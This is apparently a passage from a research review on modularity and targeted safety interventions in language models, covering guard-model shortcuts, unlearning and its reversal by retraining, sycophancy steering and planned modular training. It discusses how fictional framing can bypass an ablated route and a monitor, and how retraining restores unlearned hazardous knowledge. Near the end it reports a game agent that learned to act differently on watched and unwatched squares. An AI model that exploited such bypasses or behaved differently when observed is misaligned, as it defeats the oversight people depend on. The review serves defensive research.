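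The separation was less consistent in conversations where users kept pressing a false belief. Compared with the direction for genuine agreement, the direction for sycophantic agreement had 13 times as much effect on how soon the model first gave in, but only 1.4 times as much on how often it changed its position. The two kinds of agreement therefore probably involve different directions in the later layers but share early processing.

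The researchers also removed each behaviour's subspace and checked whether they could still detect the other behaviours from the remaining activations. They could in later layers, but as in the experiments on motion and colour, this shows only that the information was present, not that the model used it.

### A shortcut in guard models

Guard models are separate classifiers that check the requests and responses of other models for harmful content. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that many guard models treat the wording of a refusal as a sign that a response is harmless, even when the rest of the response is harmful. The training data may explain this. In one widely used dataset, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests were labelled "harmless".

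Some guards also need to recognise refusals because they report them as a separate result. Feng and colleagues tested whether they could remove the shortcut without losing this ability. In seven guards, they trained a switch for every attention head and MLP unit. The components left on had to reproduce the guard's normal judgements, while those switched off had to reproduce its mistakes when run on their own. The team then permanently disabled the switched-off components, which made up 0.7% to 8.6% of the total.

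On the main test, the average share of harmful responses that the guards missed because of the shortcut fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. It fell from 20.35% to 4.14% on a second dataset and from 17% to 4% on a third. The average F1 score for harmful content on the main test barely changed, from 75.3 to 75.0. F1 combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often its positive classifications are right. In the five guards that report refusals, the F1 score for recognising them changed by at most 2.11 points.

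A guard model that labelled more responses harmful would also miss fewer harmful ones, whether or not it still used the shortcut. This may explain part of the improvement in LlamaGuard3-1B. The ablation raised the share of harmful responses it caught from 64% to 77%, but its F1 score fell slightly, which implies that the share of its "harmful" verdicts that were correct dropped from about 70% to 56%. A general increase in "harmful" verdicts cannot explain the improvement in Qwen3Guard-0.6B, whose shortcut errors fell from 8.87% to 0.35% even though it caught slightly fewer harmful responses overall after the ablation.

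Feng and colleagues describe the shortcut and refusal recognition as partially separable, which fits the evidence. Their result is a single dissociation, since they did not look for an ablation that removes refusal recognition and leaves the shortcut. They also do not report a comparison with random components. The shortcut might be easier to disrupt than refusal recognition, especially as the training of the switches rewarded keeping normal judgements.

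The results also depended on which kind of component was disabled. In WildGuard-7B, disabling only MLP units eliminated the shortcut errors but reduced the F1 score for harmful content from 75.9 to 41.6. Disabling only attention heads preserved that score but left 16% of harmful responses open to the shortcut. Disabling some of each reduced the errors to 2.9% without lowering the score. A search restricted to either kind would therefore have made the shortcut look much harder to separate from the model's normal function.

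## What a targeted safety intervention needs beyond a dissociation

Feng and colleagues removed a shortcut from guard models and left most of their other judgements unchanged. A developer who wants to rely on such a change in a deployed model needs further kinds of evidence. This applies whether the developer removes a mechanism, suppresses it by altering activations while the model runs, or monitors it and raises an alarm when it activates.

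### Five requirements

How much safer an intervention makes a model depends on how well it meets five requirements:

1. Little off-target damage: the model keeps the abilities its users need.
2. Coverage of every route: no other mechanism in the model can produce the unwanted behaviour.
3. Validity on unfamiliar inputs: the intervention works on requests unlike those in the test set.
4. Persistence: the behaviour does not return when someone trains the model further.
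5. No new fault: the model does not acquire a bad behaviour that it lacked before.

A double dissociation is direct evidence only about off-target damage, and only for the tasks researchers tested. Suppose deleting part P stops a model from writing malware but spares its grammar, while deleting part Q does the reverse. A developer who plans to delete P needs only the first result. The result for Q helps indirectly, because it counts against the possibility that malware writing is simply more fragile than grammar. If it were, deleting enough weights to fully remove the model's ability to write malware might damage its grammar too.

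New faults are easy to miss with a cross-task ablation matrix because it records losses only on tasks chosen in advance. Deleting the weights studied in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* made Llama refuse harmless financial questions, which tests of knowledge and reasoning alone would not have revealed.

### A behaviour with two routes

Suppose a model can write malware by two routes, one for requests that state the aim plainly and one for requests that present it as part of a story. A test set contains 80 plain requests and 20 fictional ones, and the intact model complies with all 100. A researcher searches for weights that matter to these responses, finds mainly those of the plain route, and deletes that route completely. The model now complies with only the 20 fictional requests, an 80% drop in the measured behaviour.

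The model's grammar score stays at 90%. A different ablation lowers that score to 50% and leaves all 100 malware responses intact, which completes a clean double dissociation. But the benefit outside the test depends on how users phrase their requests:

| Source of requests | Plain (%) | Fictional (%) | Compliance before (%) | Compliance after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
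| Users with mixed habits | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Users who know that fiction works | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The 80% fall measures how many test requests used the deleted route, not how much of the ability the model has lost. A monitor attached to the plain route would have the same weakness, because it would catch 80% of the malware in the test but none that users obtained through fiction.

The overall score cannot distinguish an intact second route from a single route that has lost most of its capacity, but scoring plain and fictional requests separately can. If the model still complied with about 20% of each kind, one weakened route would explain the result. If it complied with every fictional request and no plain ones, that would point to a second route. The researcher could then repeat the search using the remaining compliant responses, but this would reveal further routes only for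 the kinds of request the researcher thought to include.

In this example, each route handles its own requests. If either route could handle any request, deleting one might have no visible effect, as with self-repair.

### Success without modules, and failure with them

An intervention can succeed without acting on a module. In the earlier refusal example, lowering a single threshold blocked most harmful requests but also many harmless ones. A laboratory that sends refused requests to a human reviewer might accept those extra refusals, but the maker of a general assistant probably would not. If a harmful behaviour had less margin for error than the useful ones, a developer could also stop it by weakening the whole network, as Bullinaria did with exceptions.

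An intervention can also fail even when the parts are separate. The networks of Csordás and colleagues learned two copies of addition in different weights. If a model held two copies of a harmful ability, deleting one would leave the other working. The network might also easily relearn a deleted part, even if that part was entirely separate.

Modularity is still useful to a developer because it supports predictions. If two abilities rest on separate parts of the network, the developer has some reason to expect that deleting the part behind one ability will spare the other on new questions too. A developer who doesn't know whether the parts are separate can rely only on results from tasks already tested.

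### Retraining after unlearning

Unlearning means training a finished model to lose some of its knowledge. One common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random direction while keeping its activations on ordinary text close to what they were.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, compared nine unlearning methods on three language models. They measured hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity with multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. They then continued training each model in an ordinary way on 250 million tokens of instructions, with the life-science material removed. The table shows accuracy for RMU, one of the strongest methods before retraining.

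| Model and subject | Original (%) | After RMU (%) | After retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 44.1 | 78.3 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 37.4 | 82.0 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 29.2 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 27.5 | 40.6 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 35.7 | 51.2 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 26.8 | 35.7 |

Retraining restored 64–97% of the lost accuracy in biology and 37–67% in cybersecurity. The retraining data contained no life-science material, so the models can hardly have relearned the biology from it, and most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. Some other unlearning methods showed almost no rebound, but only because they had removed little to begin with.

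A determined user would retrain the model on the missing subject. Any model can learn biology from enough biology texts, so the useful comparison is with a model that never learned it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with small models trained on Wikipedia. After unlearning with RMU, a model needed 50 steps of retraining to predict biology articles as well as an ordinary model, while models trained without the biology articles needed 325 or 350, depending on whether their training data also excluded related subjects.

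*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a method that trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text. Retraining on about half a million tokens reversed most of the effect.

All three teams were proposing alternatives to unlearning, so they stood to gain if it failed. But they used different models, data and tests, and Jin and colleagues tuned each rival method as its inventors recommended. They also cite earlier work by Doshi and Stickland, who found that ordinary training on unrelated data can restore unlearned knowledge. Harmful responses returned quickly after Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights behind them, which fits the same pattern.

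The speed of relearning is also evidence about what the removed part did. If the part stored the knowledge, the model has to learn that knowledge again. If the part only gave access to knowledge stored elsewhere, a few examples may be enough to restore access by another route. An ablation score measured before retraining can be the same in both cases.

### Does reducing sycophancy strengthen refusal?

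Changing one mechanism might improve several behaviours. For example, a model that is too eager to please may flatter users and also help them with harmful plans, so reducing sycophancy might strengthen refusal. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, September 2026) tested this idea on three Qwen3.5 models, the largest with 35 billion parameters.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a layer's activity as a few active features out of tens of thousands. For each model, they chose the feature whose activity differed most between sycophantic and independent answers to the same 1,400 requests. Adding this feature's direction to the smallest model's activity as it answered made 87.7% of its initially independent answers sycophantic. Subtracting it made 57.4% of the initially sycophantic answers independent.

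Wang and colleagues then trained the models on a mixture of sycophantic answers and ordinary instructions. They added the sycophancy direction to the activations during training and removed it before testing. Because the added direction already pushes the model toward flattering answers, training doesn't need to change the weights as much to produce them, and less sycophancy remains once the direction is removed.

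Adding the direction during training made the largest model 53.5 percentage points less sycophantic than the same training without it, but raised its refusal rate on 296 harmful requests by only 1.7 points. In the smallest model, sycophancy was 43 points lower, but refusal also fell by 7.1 points. Subtracting the direction during training made all three models more sycophantic, with little consistent effect on refusal. Adding random directions sometimes increased refusal as much as adding the chosen one, so the small gain in the largest model may not have come from reducing sycophancy.

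Sycophancy and refusal therefore dissociated. A developer may be able to change one without disturbing the other, but a single change is unlikely to improve both. A monitor for this sycophancy feature might also miss harmful compliance.

The reductions are relative to models that had just learned to be sycophantic, not to the original models, so the experiment does not test what happens when a developer makes an ordinary assistant less sycophantic.

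The results changed when the harmful requests came with pressure, such as a plea not to disappoint the user. Training on sycophantic answers lowered refusal of these requests by 7.8 points in the smallest model, 25.3 in the middle one and 27.7 in the largest. Versions trained with the added direction refused 17.6, 14.5 and 26.4 points more often, in the same order, than those trained without it. Wang and colleagues chose these versions in an exploratory search. The versions had also received larger additions than those in the main test of direct requests, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. But in the chosen version of the largest model, the gain under pressure was still 4.9 times the gain on direct requests. So an intervention can look nearly useless on one set of inputs and helpful on another with the same harmful aims.

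### Deciding where an ability will go

Researchers can try to control where an ability develops during training, instead of searching the finished network for the part behind it. In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that lets the network process each example as usual but blocks some of the resulting weight changes. If virology texts can change only one region of the network, knowledge of virology should collect there, and the developer can later delete that region.

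They first tried this with children's stories, aiming to remove what a small model had learned from stories that mentioned trees or forests. When they labelled only some of those stories, deleting the region worked better than training a model without the labelled ones. The likely reason is an effect they call absorption. Once a region has learned something useful about forests, the network also uses it for unlabelled forest stories, so it has less need to learn the same thing elsewhere. The method also made the model perform worse on other stories. When they labelled all the forest stories and adjusted for this general damage, the removal withstood retraining only about as well as RMU's did.

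A larger test showed that even a planned division may not be clean. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and directed the learning from 20 virology words, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. They measured the model's loss, or prediction error.

| Text | Increase in loss after deletion | Increase after repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
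| Hazardous biology | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| Ordinary web pages | 1.939 | 0.032 |

Deleting the units initially harmed performance on ordinary text more than on biology. The intended greater harm to biology appeared only after brief training on web pages to repair the damage, so a test immediately after the deletion would have missed it. The effect remained after retraining on two biology documents.

### Reserving parts during pretraining

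Shilov and colleagues addressed this problem during training. In each layer of their Wikipedia model, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units for biology. Training on biology articles changed only these reserved parts. For a tenth of the other articles, they set the reserved parts to zero so that the rest of the network would learn to work without them. Training on the remaining articles could change the whole network. Deleting the reserved parts after training removed the model's biology knowledge.

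At any given level of general performance, the resulting model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data. It took 350 steps to relearn biology, the same number as the model trained on neither biology nor related subjects. The method needed about 5% or 6% more computing to reach the same general performance.

The researchers measured leakage into the rest of the network in a second experiment, on stories in English and Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the network reserved for Spanish, the model retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but current models are far larger.

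Roland and colleagues extended the approach to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small MLP module to each layer for every restricted subject. During training, a virology text activates both the shared network and the virology module. It always updates the module but updates the shared network only some of the time (half the time in their main experiment). A developer can then switch each module on or off, so four modules give 16 versions of one model.

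Each score is the fraction of ordinary training that a standard model would need to perform equally well. In an experiment with children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics whose modules were on and 0.61 on a topic whose module was off. Separate models trained on filtered data scored 0.96 on topics left in the data and 0.65 on a topic filtered out. Much of what helps a model predict any story is general knowledge of language, so a model can score fairly high even on a missing topic.

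GRAM also closely matched filtering on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Training with GRAM took no more computation than training one ordinary model, whereas filtering took five times as much to produce five versions. When half the training data had no labels, the score on the restricted subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. Roland and colleagues do not know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would strengthen or weaken the separation.

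*Memorization Sinks* (2025) applies a related method to memorised passages. In the method's simplest form, one part of a layer learns only from the passage to be isolated, and the rest learns from everything else.

### Moving knowledge in a finished model

Most developers already have trained models, and Jin and colleagues tried to add the division after training. They worked with mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. Their method, REX, adds eight experts to every layer, which begin as copies of the experts used more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. Further training updates only the new experts on hazardous text and only the old ones on ordinary text, while the router learns to send each kind of text to the corresponding experts. The developer then removes the new experts and applies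 a light version of RMU to the remaining model.

The table shows accuracy on hazardous biology at different points.

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 (%) | Intern-S2 (%) | Gemma 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts removed | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| New experts removed, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| The same, then retrained | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Retrained with the new experts in place, then without them | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

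Removing the experts alone left a great deal of hazardous knowledge in the model, but the effect was specific to those experts. In Intern-S2, removing the new experts lowered accuracy by about 15 points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen old experts lowered it by only half a point.

Jin and colleagues report that REX is the only method they tested whose effect survives further training. This holds in the last row, where the developer retrains the complete model and removes the experts before release. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have those experts and can retrain only what is left, as in the fourth row. After this retraining, accuracy in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 returned almost exactly to its level before RMU, which suggests that only the loss from removing the experts lasted. Even so, models given the same RMU treatment without REX recovered further, to between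 71.5% and 81.0%.

The method also had side effects. Qwen3.5's score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell from 82.4% to 77.2% after the full biology treatment. Ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of that test but accounted for 57% to 75% of the fall across the three models. In Gemma 4, removing cybersecurity knowledge lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 71.4% to 53.6%, although most of this loss disappeared after retraining.

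### Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) wanted to build a language model whose parts resemble the brain's networks for language, logic, social reasoning and general world knowledge. Safety was not their main aim. They made four copies of every transformer block in a small pretrained model, and a router sends each token to one copy.

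The researchers first trained the copies on 3,055 worked examples, in which another language model had assigned each sentence to one of the four domains. They then trained only the router on the same examples. Finally, they trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary instructions without assigning sentences to domains. The early specialisation largely survived this final stage.

*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), a later account of the project, reports that removing the logic expert greatly reduced scores on mathematics, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. On two broad tests, some groups of questions each depended on a different expert, while others depended on several. The division did little harm to performance. The version built on Llama averaged 36.3% on six reasoning tests, compared with 35.8% for an ordinary model trained on the same data and 33.6% for a version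 that at first sent sentences to random experts. The divided model needs more memory than the ordinary one because it stores four copies of each block.

This model also lets us check functional localisers, which select units by their activity. The localisers for language and demanding reasoning mostly picked out units in the language and logic experts, but the theory of mind localiser did not pick out the social expert. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute this failure to the localiser's small set of test stories. The failure is a further reason to doubt Jamaa and colleagues' negative result for theory of mind.

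### Why a planned division is stronger evidence

A researcher who decides how to divide a network before training it knows which examples could change which weights, regardless of what a later ablation shows. In a network that is already trained, the researcher chooses a part because ablating it has the desired effect, so that effect is weaker evidence of modularity.

Training can also prepare the network for the ablation. Shilov and colleagues' model had often processed text with its biology parts set to zero, so deleting them did not put the other layers in an unfamiliar state. The subtractivity assumption, that the undamaged parts keep working as before, is therefore much safer than for an ordinary network. Keeping biology articles from changing the other weights also makes those weights less likely to learn the same knowledge, though they can still learn it from unlabelled text.

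These advantages make an intervention more likely to cover every route and withstand retraining, but the tests are still necessary. The deletion that harmed performance on web text more than on biology followed a planned division, as did the removal of experts that left Qwen3.5 with 62.9% accuracy on hazardous biology. No division can cleanly separate two abilities that need the same knowledge, and much of the knowledge needed to understand a dangerous virus is ordinary cell biology.

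A planned division also requires someone to label the unwanted material, which is easier for a subject such as virology than for a behaviour such as deception. Cloud and colleagues tested a simple behaviour in a game, where they wanted an agent to walk to a diamond rather than a ghost. They could check its choice in only some rounds, and the agent could tell which squares they were watching. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid watched ghosts and go to nearby unwatched ones. The researchers then gave the agent two experts and used each checked round to change only the expert for the square the agent had reached. When they used the diamond expert alone, checking 5% of squares worked about as well as checking six times as many with the other methods.
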